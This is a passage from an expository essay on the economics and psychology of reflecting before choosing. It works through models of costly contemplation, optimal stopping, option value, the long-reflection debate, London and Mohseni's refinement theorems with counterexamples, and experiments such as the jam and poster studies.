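V(A) = max_G { E[ max_{p∈A} E(U(p) | G) ] − c(G) }.

Here U(p) is the uncertain utility of option p, G is a way of thinking, and c(G) is its cost. The person picks the way of thinking that suits the menu, then takes the option she rates highest given what she has learned.

Other people can't observe her thinking, only which menus she prefers. Ergin and Sarver prove that her preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when she behaves as the formula describes. One axiom requires that, when she may receive a fixed dish instead of the one she chooses, changing the fixed dish does not change which menu she prefers. As a result, no way of thinking can change her average rating of any single option. Ergin and Sarver derive this result from how a person chooses, and it is very close to the refinement reflection principle, which London and Mohseni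 assume.

Her choices reveal only part of what she thinks about her tastes. They cannot separate how probable a preference is from how strong it is, as with the donor and her two moral theories. They also don't reveal ways of thinking that she could use but never finds worth the cost. Choices can still show which of two people has lower costs of thinking. If both rate single dishes alike, and the first prefers a menu to a fixed dish whenever the second does, then the first has the lower costs.

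Another axiom requires that adding options never makes a menu worse, since the person can ignore them. The nurse in the week of noise violates it. Committing to the job now is worth 10 to her and keeping both options open until Friday is worth 9.75, so she would rather rule out staying put. The model therefore fits only people who trust their later choices.

Those people can take some practical advice from the restaurant example. The nurse should not spend a week working out how she feels about night shifts if she could learn from one phone call that the hospital needs only day staff. London and Mohseni describe rational choice as two stages, "refine, then maximize", but it is often better to find out what is on offer before refining anything. Thinking ahead makes more sense when the offer will come with a short deadline, because she may not have time to think afterwards.

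### Aversion to thinking

People sometimes prefer a smaller menu because choosing from a large one is tiring. In *The Price of Flexibility*, Ortoleva (2008) describes a customer choosing a mobile phone provider. Provider A offers three calling plans, B offers those and three more, and C offers 40, including B's six. She might prefer B to A because it gives her more choice, but also prefer B to C because comparing 40 plans is too much work. Ergin and Sarver's model cannot explain the second preference, since a customer in their model could go to C and look at only six plans.

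Ortoleva separates how good a menu is from how hard it is to choose from:

W(A) = (expected value of the best option in A) − C(A).

C(A) is the cost of thinking that a person expects when choosing from menu A, and it is zero if A has only one option. Ortoleva calls a person thinking averse if she chooses a single option over a menu whenever she would prefer that option even if thinking had no cost. Under further axioms, the cost of thinking has two parts, a search cost that rises with the number of options and an introspection cost that depends on how precisely she has to know her own tastes to pick the best one.

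Ortoleva cites a 2006 experiment by Salgado as direct evidence of such preferences. Participants had to choose one of 50 lotteries, but could first ask a computer to replace the 50 with five drawn at random, which they could not see beforehand. About 48 per cent did so, as did 32 per cent of those who started with 25 lotteries. Participants could have made the choice easier by looking at any five lotteries and ignoring the rest, so this result is hard to explain with a theory in which people ignore options freely. Regret does not seem to explain it either, since people behaved much the same whether or not they expected to learn which lottery had been best.

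Thinking aversion matters for value refinement because refinement makes menus longer. Suppose the nurse splits every version of the job in two at each step, so that she has two versions, then four, then eight. In the earlier table, the third refinement was worth 0.5 after subtracting its cost. If comparing each extra version costs her 0.2, going from four versions to eight costs another 0.8, so she should stop after the second refinement. London and Mohseni's model uses a fixed cost, which doesn't include this increase.

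### Why slow choices are often worse

Economists and psychologists have also studied when to stop thinking about choices that take only seconds, such as which of two snacks to eat. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) model a person who is unsure how much she values each of two options. While she thinks, she receives noisy signals of their value, and each moment of thinking reduces her payoff by the same amount. The signals need not come from outside, since Strzalecki (2023), in *Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, also counts introspection and memory as sources of information.

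She starts with a normal distribution for the worth of each option, with variance σ₀². If α² measures the noise in her signals, the variance after she has thought for time t is

σₜ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + t/α²).

Suppose the nurse measures time in hours, and σ₀ and α are both 1. Her variance for each option falls from 1 to 1/2 in the first hour, but only from 1/10 to 1/11 in the tenth. The change in the gap between her two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 in the first hour and about 0.13 in the tenth.

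If she initially rates the job 0.5 above staying put, the first hour of thought has a 31 per cent chance of reversing her ranking and is worth about 0.20 to her. After nine hours, another hour is worth only about 0.05, even if the two options are tied. If she loses 0.1 for each hour she spends thinking, she should therefore start thinking but stop after nine hours.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove in general that the person should stop as soon as the gap between her two ratings reaches a threshold, which falls steadily towards zero over time. It falls because each further hour changes her ratings less, and because if the ratings are still close after a long time, the options are probably about equally good, so it matters little which she picks. The second reason doesn't apply in an older version of the model, which assumes that the person knows how much better one option is, but not which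 one. She would then attribute a long tie to bad luck and keep requiring as much evidence as before.

Because the threshold falls, she accepts weaker evidence the longer she deliberates, which helps explain why slower choices are often less accurate. If b is the net evidence at which she stops and δ is the true difference in worth between the options, the odds that she has chosen correctly are exp(δb/α²). When δ and α are both 1, she is right 88 per cent of the time if she stops at b = 2, and 73 per cent if she stops at b = 1.

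Differences between decisions add to this effect. When one option is much better, the signals are clear and she decides quickly, so her slow decisions are mostly the hard ones. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, averaged over many decisions, these effects are at least as strong as the benefit of more information, provided her initial beliefs fit the decisions she faces. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to people who know one option better than the other, and finds that they should begin by thinking only about the less familiar one, which for the nurse is the new job.

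None of this means that thinking longer makes a particular choice worse. If someone else stopped the nurse at a random moment, she would choose better the longer she had been thinking. Fudenberg and colleagues note in an earlier version of their work, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), that slower choices do become more accurate in experiments that reward speed. So if people often regret decisions they agonised over, the reason may be that those decisions were harder.

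*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports evidence from board games that fits the model, but whether a move is good does not depend on the player's values. The model's predictions also depend on the cost of thinking being constant. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the cost can change freely over time, almost any pattern of choices and response times is optimal for some cost function.

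Fudenberg and colleagues treat a persistent tie as a reason to stop, while London and Mohseni treat conflict as a reason to reflect further. These views are compatible because they involve different kinds of thinking. If the nurse still rates both the job and staying put at 10 after nine hours, she has little to gain from comparing them again. But day shifts could still be worth 13 and night shifts 7, and she would never discover this by weighing the job as a whole. A long tie is therefore a good reason to stop comparing the same two options and try dividing one of them.

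### Deciding how long to decide

To use any of these rules, the nurse must estimate how much she would gain from more thought, and that estimate also takes thought. She might then wonder how long to spend on the estimate, and how long to spend deciding that. The philosopher Holly Smith discussed the problem in a 1991 essay, "Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?"

One reply is that stopping can be rational even if nobody decided to stop. The nurse may always sleep on important decisions because her mother did, and the habit may serve her well even though she never calculated its benefits. This reply explains how people avoid the regress in practice, but it doesn't help the nurse much if she wants to know whether the habit suits the decision she faces now.

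Another reply is that less is at stake at each successive level. Suppose that reflecting for exactly the right length of time would be worth at most 0.5 more to her than taking the week. Then calculating that length is worth at most 0.5, and so is deciding how carefully to calculate it. If the time needed for even a rough calculation is worth more to her than that, she should just take the week. But 0.5 is itself an estimate, which she has to accept without further calculation.

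In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) considers an agent that can choose among acts, among ways of choosing an act, among ways of choosing those, and so on beyond every finite level. He shows that this regress leads to a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. In that model, the agent picks whatever seems best to it, so economists can describe an agent of limited rationality this way without contradicting themselves.

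This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't ensure that the agent reflects for long enough. Someone who badly underrates reflection will stop too soon, even though she chose what seemed best to her. Lipman's result also means that everyone must eventually rely on her present values. When the nurse decides whether to spend another evening thinking, she has to use her current view of what an evening is worth.

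Ergin and Sarver avoid the regress in another way. Their axioms describe a person's choices, and costly thinking is only a way of representing those choices. They quote Lipman's later remark that asking whether the person could carry out such thinking amounts to asking whether "an agent is able to do whatever it is that he does". This is a good defence of their theory as a description of behaviour, but the theory doesn't give the nurse the advice she wants.

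### Acts that cannot be undone

Stopping too early matters less if one can change course later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined decisions such as whether to build on a natural area, where the benefits are uncertain and nobody can restore the land afterwards. They showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. Economists call the advantage of keeping the choice open "option value".

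Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4. Acting now has an expected value of ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. If the agent waits to find out which, it will act only in the good case, so waiting has an expected value of ½ × 6 = 3, minus the value lost through delay. Waiting is therefore better if that loss is less than 2.

The size of this advantage depends on the act being irreversible. Suppose the agent could act at once and, if the act turned out badly, undo it before it did any harm.

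| Cost of undoing the act | Worth of acting now | Waiting is better if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 2 |

If the agent can undo the act without loss, it should try the act and see, as the nurse could in a trial week. If it would lose 4 or more by undoing the act, undoing it would be no better than living with the result.

The same calculation applies when the agent waits to learn about its values, as long as it has something to learn. The answer must also be reliable enough, as in the off-switch game. If delay lowers the payoff by 1, waiting is better only if the chance of a wrong answer is below 20 per cent.

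Waiting can be irreversible too, because the hospital might withdraw its offer before Friday. If the probability of that is q, waiting is worth 3(1 − q), which is better than acting now if q is below two-thirds. The nurse has to ask which mistake would be harder to correct. She could probably leave the new job after six months, but the hospital might not make the offer again.

### A long reflection for a whole civilisation

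Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, have applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level. It should then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything that would commit it to one, such as settling other star systems. Ord guesses that this "long reflection" might justifiably take centuries or more, while most of life went on as usual.

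The argument relies on how little humanity would lose by waiting. Each year, the expansion of the universe carries away only about one in several billion of the galaxies that humanity could otherwise affect. On that measure, a delay of a thousand years would put less than a millionth of them out of reach. If the values people hold today are seriously wrong, acting on them across many galaxies could be a far greater loss.

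But humanity also has to survive the delay. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000 each year, humanity would have about a 10 per cent chance of dying out within a thousand years, compared with about 1 per cent if the annual chance were 1 in 100,000. This is why Ord wants safety to come before reflection. The calculation also leaves out people who would suffer during the delay from problems that faster change might have solved.

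The economist Robin Hanson criticized the proposal in a 2021 blog post, "'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea". He argued that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life and comes mostly from many small choices, which add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. In his view, preventing such change for centuries would take far more control over people's lives than preventing a few specific disasters, and would amount to a world government.

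Hanson also argued that the long reflection would change the values of the people living through it. They would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could block the ending, and the reflection might last forever.

Ord could reply that the restrictions need to cover only a few very large decisions, such as sending the first ships to other stars. This would require much less control than stopping all irreversible change, but it would also protect much less, since small choices can shift values a great deal while the large decisions are postponed. MacAskill accepts part of the problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he describes the long reflection as an ideal that the world is unlikely to reach. He suggests aiming for a "morally exploratory world", in which many cultures and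 political systems can try different ideas. He also admits that societies may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

The earlier example can include Hanson's worry that reflection might never end. Suppose acting on present values is worth +6 or −4 with equal chance, and reflection that never ends is worth 0. Reflecting first is better if the chance of never finishing is below two-thirds. But if present values have a 90 per cent chance of leading to the good result, acting now is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4, or 5. Reflecting first is worth at most 5.4, so even an 8 per cent chance of never finishing makes acting now the better choice.

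## Proofs about reflection when other agents are involved

In most of the examples so far, the nurse's reflection changes only her own choice. But other people may notice what she has learned, or guess it from what she does, and change their behaviour too. Economists have long known that free information can leave everyone worse off when others respond this way. London and Mohseni argue that value refinement still brings gains in such settings, and they prove one theorem about conflicts between two players and another about bargaining.

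### How free information can hurt

Suppose two farmers grow the same crop in neighbouring valleys. A blight will destroy one farmer's harvest, with equal chance for each, and the other farmer will have 100 sacks. A farmer with h sacks has a utility of √h, so the first few sacks matter most. If they agree to share whatever survives, each is sure of 50 sacks and a utility of 7.07. If they don't, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5.

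Suppose someone publishes a free and perfectly accurate forecast before the farmers have made the agreement. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility, judged before the forecast, falls from 7.07 to 5. Good's theorem does not apply because it assumes that the agent has the same options with or without the evidence, and here the forecast removes the option of sharing. The forecast would have done no harm if the farmers had signed the agreement first.

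Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) assumed that markets were perfect and costless, so the harm does not depend on fees or the difficulty of finding a trading partner.

The farmers lose because the forecast is public, but keeping information private may not help. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) describes an insurer that could buy information about whether a customer will suffer a loss. The customer does not see this information, but she sees whether the insurer offers her a policy. She infers from an offer that her risk is lower than she thought, so she will pay less for cover. The insurer will therefore pay nothing for the information, however likely the loss was to begin with.

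The farmers' joint harvest is 100 sacks whichever valley the blight hits, so someone who owned both farms would not care about the forecast. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, shows that the same can be true of a whole economy. If people share risks in competitive markets, and their combined demand is what a single imaginary owner of all the wealth would choose, better information makes them all worse off, even though that owner would be indifferent to it.

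Information can also help people protect themselves. If an early warning allowed the unlucky farmer to save more than about 17 sacks, each farmer would expect to do better with the forecast than with the agreement. *The Two Faces of Information* shows when the lost insurance outweighs this benefit, making even free, precise public information undesirable.

### The arborist and the baker

London and Mohseni introduce their results with a story about an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange in the wild. Both want it, and they can either divide it or fight over the whole orange and risk getting nothing. Whatever one gains, the other seems bound to lose.

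Before doing either, they think and talk about what each wants the orange for. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. They find several ways to divide the orange, one of which gives both people what they want.

In their negotiation book *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury tell a similar story about two children who quarrel over an orange and cut it in half. One eats the fruit and throws away the peel, while the other uses the peel for a cake and throws away the fruit. In an earlier version of their paper, London and Mohseni say their results support the usual advice to separate people's positions from their interests.

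The story is less clearly about refining values. The arborist presumably already knew that he wanted the seeds. He learned that the baker did not want them, which is a fact about someone else. The story fits value refinement better if he had thought only of "the orange" and had to work out which part mattered to him.

### Refining an act in a zero-sum game

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what everyone does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy may involve choosing at random. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

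London and Mohseni's Theorem 10 is about a two-player zero-sum game in which each player has two acts. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose at random. One player then divides an act into two versions. The versions may change both players' payoffs, but neither player expects their payoffs to rise or fall on average, as the refinement reflection principle requires. They prove that the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium, which was zero before the refinement, is now positive.

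For example, Ines and Karl play a game in which each shows heads or tails of a coin. Ines wins 1 from Karl if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they don't. In equilibrium, each shows heads half the time and has an expected payoff of 0. Ines then notices that she has two ways of showing heads. Whatever Karl does, one way is worth 1 more to her than she had assumed and the other 1 less. Karl also finds one of her two ways 1 better for him and the other 1 worse.

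Ines will use only the version she prefers. Karl responds by showing heads a quarter of the time, which makes heads and tails equally good for her again. In the new equilibrium they can expect:

| | Ines | Karl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer the same version | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| They prefer different versions | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the two rows are equally likely, the expected total is 0.5. Ines always gets the version she likes, and half the time it suits Karl as well.

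The theorem assumes common knowledge, meaning that both players know the new payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on. This matters to Ines because Karl's response reduces her gain. If he did not know about her discovery and kept showing heads half the time, she could show heads every time and expect 1 instead of 0.5.

### What happens when the players disagree

The proof depends on the second row of the table. London and Mohseni say that when the players prefer different versions, neither version dominates, and the total stays at zero in expectation. The claim about dominance is wrong for the coin game. Ines chooses how to show heads, so if one version is better for her whatever Karl does, she will use it even if he hates it. The total is then her gain minus his loss.

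In the table her gain and his loss cancel because they are the same size. Suppose instead that each version changes Karl's payoff by 3, and that they prefer the same version with probability p. The expected total is

p × ½(1 + 3) + (1 − p) × ½(1 − 3) = 3p − 1,

which is negative if p is below one-third. At p = ¼ it is −0.25. As the theorem is worded, the players need only believe that the changes in their payoffs are not perfectly anti-correlated. Ines and Karl meet this condition, since they agree one time in four, but refinement still lowers the expected total.

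The proof itself also assumes that the payoff changes are interchangeable, so swapping them does not alter their joint probabilities, and that their covariance is not negative, which roughly means that they do not tend to oppose each other. If Ines's changes can be swapped with Karl's, his losses when they disagree are on average the same size as her gains, and the step holds. In the example with larger stakes for Karl, the covariance is at least zero only if p is at least one half, which also makes the total positive.

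These are substantial assumptions about people in conflict. If two shops have competed for the same customers for years, each will expect most of the other's new ideas to be bad for it. Their experience suggests that the payoff changes will tend to oppose each other. They may be wrong, as the arborist and the baker were, but the theorem doesn't show that they are, because it assumes players who already believe their interests might coincide.

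London and Mohseni accept that their result fails if the players are certain that every refinement will preserve the zero-sum structure, as in chess or poker. They consider such conflict unusual in markets, diplomacy and evolution. Chess players still have good reason to look for better moves, but each gains only what the other loses. In the coin game, the second row would then always apply, so Ines would gain 0.5 at Karl's expense.

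### Whose gain, and in which equilibrium?

A higher total does not always help both players. In the original coin game, where every change is worth 1, Karl expects 0 if they agree half the time. If they agree only 40 per cent of the time, the expected total is still positive at 0.4, but Ines expects 0.5 and Karl expects −0.1. He would then give up some utility to stop her from thinking about how she shows heads.

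The second version of London and Mohseni's paper claimed that both players gain in expectation if the payoff changes are small and independent of each other. But its own calculation showed no gain for the player who does not refine, apart from terms that are negligible when the changes are small. London and Mohseni then argued that the total gain must be shared, because otherwise the refining player would want to change strategy. This does not follow, because the refining player has no reason to change strategy merely because the other player gained nothing. The fourth version claims only that the players' total expected payoff rises.

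The theorem also counts only the best equilibrium. Ines and Karl's game has just one, but refinement can create several. Suppose it produced one equilibrium worth 1 to each player and another worth −2 to each. The total gain under the theorem would be 2. But if the players were equally likely to end up in either equilibrium, their expected total would be −1, and they would do better not to refine. London and Mohseni's result therefore applies most directly to players who can talk beforehand and agree on which equilibrium to play.

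### When a shared task divides into working and shirking

The theorem covers only games that begin as zero-sum. If two people are already cooperating, refinement can make both of them worse off.

Suppose two colleagues share a task and have never distinguished between doing it properly (working) and doing as little as possible (shirking). Each gets 3 if both work and 1 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 5 and the other gets 0. While they don't notice the difference, each is equally likely to do either, so the task is worth (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25, to each.

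Once both see the distinction, each gets 5 instead of 3 by shirking if the other doesn't shirk, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to shirk, and each gets 1. Yet they satisfied the refinement reflection principle, because the two versions of the task averaged 2.25, and they could even have known in advance that the versions would differ.

It would be no use for one of them to resist reflecting. If only one sees the distinction, she will shirk while the other continues to do either at random. Each person's payoff then depends on who has reflected:

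| | The other does not reflect | The other reflects |
|---|---|---|
| She does not reflect | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| She reflects | 3 | 1 |

In both columns, she does better by reflecting, and the same is true for her colleague. Whether to reflect is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had reflected. London and Mohseni's theorem about a single agent holds for each of them separately, since reflecting raises her payoff from 2.25 to 3 if her colleague's behaviour stays the same. It fails as advice to both of them because her colleague can reason the same way.

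London and Mohseni conclude that apparent conflicts are fragile and may disappear when people describe their options more finely. The shirking game suggests that cooperation can be fragile for the same reason. Before the colleagues reflected, cooperation required only that each prefer doing the task to refusing it, but afterwards it also required each to prefer working to shirking. *Relational Communication* (2019) credits Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris with the general point that extra information can add such conditions and so leave fewer possible equilibria. In its model of a long-term relationship, a person who is willing to cooperate on average over several situations may become unwilling once she learns from public information which one she is in.

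Expecting to work together again can reverse the result. Suppose that each task is followed by another with probability δ, and that each colleague works until the other shirks, then shirks forever. Working throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) to each. Shirking at once is worth 5 now and 1 on each later task, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Working is at least as good if δ is one half or more. The colleagues can then get 3 each per task, which is better than the 2.25 they got before they saw the difference. So examining a shared arrangement is safer if people expect it to last and can see what the other is doing.

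### Dividing the orange by bargaining

London and Mohseni model the orange itself with Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. Two parties can divide something if they agree on how. If they don't, they get fixed disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂. Nash's solution is the division that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the parties get from it. Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions. It leaves no improvement for both parties unused, it treats parties in identical positions identically, and it does not change when options that nobody chose disappear. It also does not depend on the units or zero point of either party's utilities, so it avoids the problem that the donor had in comparing two moral theories.

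Refinement lets the parties divide the orange's seeds and rind separately, instead of only dividing the orange as a whole. Each party puts some weight on the seeds and the rest on the rind, and its payoff is the weighted sum of its shares. By Theorem 11, if the parties begin in symmetrical positions and might turn out to have different weights, both expect a higher payoff from bargaining after refinement than before it.

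Suppose the arborist puts 0.8 on the seeds and 0.2 on the rind, while the baker puts 0.2 on the seeds and 0.8 on the rind. Each values a share of either part in proportion to its size, and disagreement is worth 0 to both. If they split the seeds and the rind evenly, each gets 0.5. If the baker then trades a tenth of the seeds for a tenth of the rind, both gain 0.06, because each loses 0.02 on one part and gains 0.08 on the other. They can keep trading until the arborist has all the seeds and the baker has all the rind, which is worth 0.8 to each.

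Corollary 12 shows that the gains increase as the parties' preferences diverge. It holds fixed each party's probability of having any given weights and varies only how the two parties' weights are correlated. For example, each party might be equally likely to put a weight of 0.8 on either the seeds or the rind.

| Chance that they favour different parts | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
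| 1/2 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

If they favour the same part, they have nothing to trade and each still gets 0.5. The gain is largest when each cares about only one part and those parts differ, because each then gets everything it wants and its payoff doubles to 1.

The theorem assumes that extra seeds or rind become less valuable the more one already has, which makes the gains smaller. If the value of a share is its square root, half of everything is worth 0.71 to each party. If each party gives its favourite part a weight of 0.8 and the other part 0.2, each ends up with 16/17 of its favourite part and 1/17 of the other, worth 0.82 to it.

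As with the nurse's week of noise, such gains are real only if the new weights are accurate. Suppose both parties actually care equally about seeds and rind, but reflection has persuaded them otherwise. They would make the same trade and believe that the value of what each had rose from 0.71 to 0.82, when it actually fell to 0.61.

### A baker who loses by refinement

London and Mohseni's proof that both parties gain relies on a property they call "expansion monotonicity". Under this property, neither party's payoff from Nash's solution falls when the set of possible agreements grows and the disagreement payoffs stay the same. But Nash's solution does not have this property in general, as the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky pointed out in 1975.

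It can fail even for the orange. Suppose the arborist cares only about the seeds, while the baker puts 0.6 on the seeds and 0.4 on the rind. Values are again proportional to shares. If the two cannot agree, they will fight, which is worth −1 to each. If they can only divide the orange without separating the seeds from the rind, each gets half, worth 0.5.

Once they can divide the parts separately, the baker should get all the rind, since the arborist doesn't want it. If the arborist gets a share s of the seeds, his payoff is s and hers is 1 − 0.6s. Nash's solution maximises

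(s + 1)(2 − 0.6s),

which keeps rising until s is 1. The arborist gets all the seeds, worth 1 to him, and the baker gets only the rind, worth 0.4 to her. She had 0.5 before they distinguished the seeds from the rind. The solution gives him the seeds because he values them more on these scales, and the prospect of a costly fight makes the baker's loss look small by comparison. If the fight were worth 0 instead of −1, he would get only five-sixths of the seeds and she would keep exactly 0.5.

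Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives the parties gains in proportion to the most each could gain. In this example each could gain at most 1, so the rule gives them equal payoffs of 0.625. Both would then benefit from refinement, although their total payoff of 1.25 would be less than the 1.4 under Nash's solution.

Part of Theorem 11 can be saved without expansion monotonicity. Suppose both parties have the same disagreement payoff d, and that the value of a share depends on its size in the same way for both parts. Half of everything is then worth the same amount, b, to each party, whatever their weights turn out to be. They can still choose this division after refinement, so the product that Nash's solution maximises cannot fall below (b − d)². The average of two gains is never less than the square root of their product, which means that

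(u₁ + u₂)/2 − d ≥ √((u₁ − d)(u₂ − d)) ≥ b − d.

The average payoff therefore cannot fall below b. If the weights differ, a small trade like the one between the arborist and the baker leaves both better off than they would be with half of everything, so the product rises, and the average with it. In the example with the fight, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7 even though the baker loses.

For each party to *expect* a gain, they must also be equally likely to end up in either position. If the baker thinks she is as likely to have the arborist's tastes as her own, she expects (1 + 0.4)/2, or 0.7, and should welcome refinement. But if she already knows that he will be the one who cares only about seeds, she expects 0.4 and should refuse. Theorem 11 requires symmetry only in the parties' preferences before refinement, and both of them do value half the orange at 0.5. It needs a further condition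 that their prospects after refinement are symmetrical too. (The theorem also excludes values that are exactly proportional to shares, but making each extra bit of seed or rind very slightly less valuable would barely change these numbers.)

The baker is then in a position like the farmers'. Before either party knows its tastes, both can agree to divide the parts of the orange separately and share the expected gain. Once the baker knows she will lose from this agreement, she will insist on dividing the orange as a whole.

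The parties also need to know each other's weights, and a party that has reflected may not report them honestly. In the earlier case where disagreement is worth 0, the arborist puts weights of 0.8 on the seeds and 0.2 on the rind, and the baker puts 0.2 and 0.8. If the baker claims to put 0.75 on the seeds and the arborist believes her, Nash's solution gives her all the rind and a third of the seeds. By her true weights, this is worth 0.87 to her, compared with 0.8 if she tells the truth. The arborist's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.53, which leaves him with almost no gain from the discovery that he and the baker want different things.

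## Controlled experiments on people who reflect before choosing

Whether reflection helps often depends on how far a person can trust the ratings she ends up with, and no proof can settle that. Psychologists and economists have mainly run two kinds of experiments on the question. One kind compares a group asked to reflect before choosing with a group that does not reflect. The other shows people their earlier choices and lets them reconsider.

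### What counts as a better decision

To find out whether a week's thought had raised the nurse's expected utility, an experimenter would need to know what each option was truly worth to her. Nobody can observe that, so experimenters use substitute measures.

| Measure | A good result for the nurse | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | She picks the job that experienced nurses rate highest | Her tastes may differ from theirs |
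| Consistency | She makes the same choice however the hospital words the offer | She may be consistently wrong |
| Later satisfaction or regret | She is glad of her choice a year later | She might have been just as glad of the other one |
| Match with stated values | She says evenings matter most and keeps her evenings free | Reflection may have distorted what she says |

It is also hard to measure what people thought before they reflected. In costly-contemplation models, people work out what they want only when they have a reason to, so asking for a rating may itself start them thinking. In the model of this kind that Elie Ofek, Muhamet Yildiz and Ernan Haruvy developed and tested in 2007, an earlier decision can affect how people later value the options. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning only some people to reflect. The ratings from the rest then show roughly what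 the people who reflected would have said without reflecting.

### Explaining one's tastes

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam that experts had already rated. Some of the students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.11 on average, compared with about 0.55 for students who gave no reasons.

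In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Rating all the attributes seems to have made the courses look more alike, because most courses have both good and bad points.

But someone who likes a jam that experts dislike isn't necessarily mistaken. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection to the earlier work themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and looked for a measure based on the choosers' own opinions. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they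 liked or disliked each poster, and the others answered questions about their studies. Each woman then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned participants to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it. She also asked how much they liked it and what price they would sell it for.

| | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
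|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters (out of 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of humorous posters | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Share who took an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Rating of the chosen poster, before choosing | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Later satisfaction (0 is average) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues think people often cannot tell why they like something, so they list the reasons that are easiest to put into words. The women found about twice as many reasons to like the humorous posters as to dislike them. They then adopted the opinions their reasons implied, but went back to their usual way of judging pictures once the poster was on the wall.

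This is much like the nurse's week of noise. The women who gave reasons rated their chosen poster slightly higher when they chose it, so only the phone call showed that they had done worse.

The result is also relevant to the refinement reflection principle, although giving reasons is not quite the same as dividing an option into versions. Giving reasons lowered the average rating of the art posters by about 1 point and raised that of the humorous ones by about 1.6. A woman who knew this in advance should expect her own ratings to shift in the same directions on average. She could satisfy the principle by changing her present ratings to the ones she expects to give later, but the phone calls suggest this would be a mistake.

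The explanation fits less well for women who took an art poster. Among them, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied later (−0.10 compared with 0.23). Giving reasons had not led them to choose a humorous poster, so their lower satisfaction needs another explanation. They might have picked the wrong painting, or the difference might be due to chance, since one group had only 14 women and the other 19.

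The effect was also concentrated among women who had taken few art courses, whose average satisfaction was −0.54 if they gave reasons and 0.21 if they didn't. Among women with more training the difference was much smaller, perhaps because their reasons fitted what they already felt. The nurse has worked hospital shifts for years, so she may be less likely to talk herself into something.

Wilson and colleagues do not conclude that people should avoid introspection. In earlier experiments, people who concentrated on their feelings without trying to explain them did not change their attitudes in this way. The nurse may therefore learn more by picturing a school night at work and noticing how she feels than by listing reasons. Repeating the analysis might not help her. In another of the group's studies, people who analysed their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as people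 who did so once.

### Distraction instead of thought

A more radical claim is that people choose better if they stop thinking about the decision. In 2006 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues gave people information about several cars, then had them either think for four minutes or solve anagrams. When there were many features to consider, those who had solved anagrams more often picked the car with the most good features. Dijksterhuis attributed this to unconscious thought, which he believed could weigh more information than conscious thought.

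Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker tested 98 Australian students and found no clear advantage for distraction. He then combined 17 experiments and found little evidence of one. In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) looked for conditions that would produce the effect and reported further failures to replicate it.

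The largest test came from Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*. They tested 399 people under the conditions that earlier work suggested were most favourable to the effect, but found no sign of it. In their meta-analysis, the earlier positive results came from studies with small samples. They concluded that there is no reliable evidence that a short distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation.

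This removes an argument against reflection but doesn't support reflection, because deliberation did not clearly beat distraction either. The measure is also crude. If the best car is the one with the most good features, someone who cares mainly about legroom is counted as choosing badly when she picks a roomier car with fewer good features. The history of this claim is also a reason for caution about the jam and poster studies, which each had fewer than 50 participants.

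### Showing people their own inconsistencies

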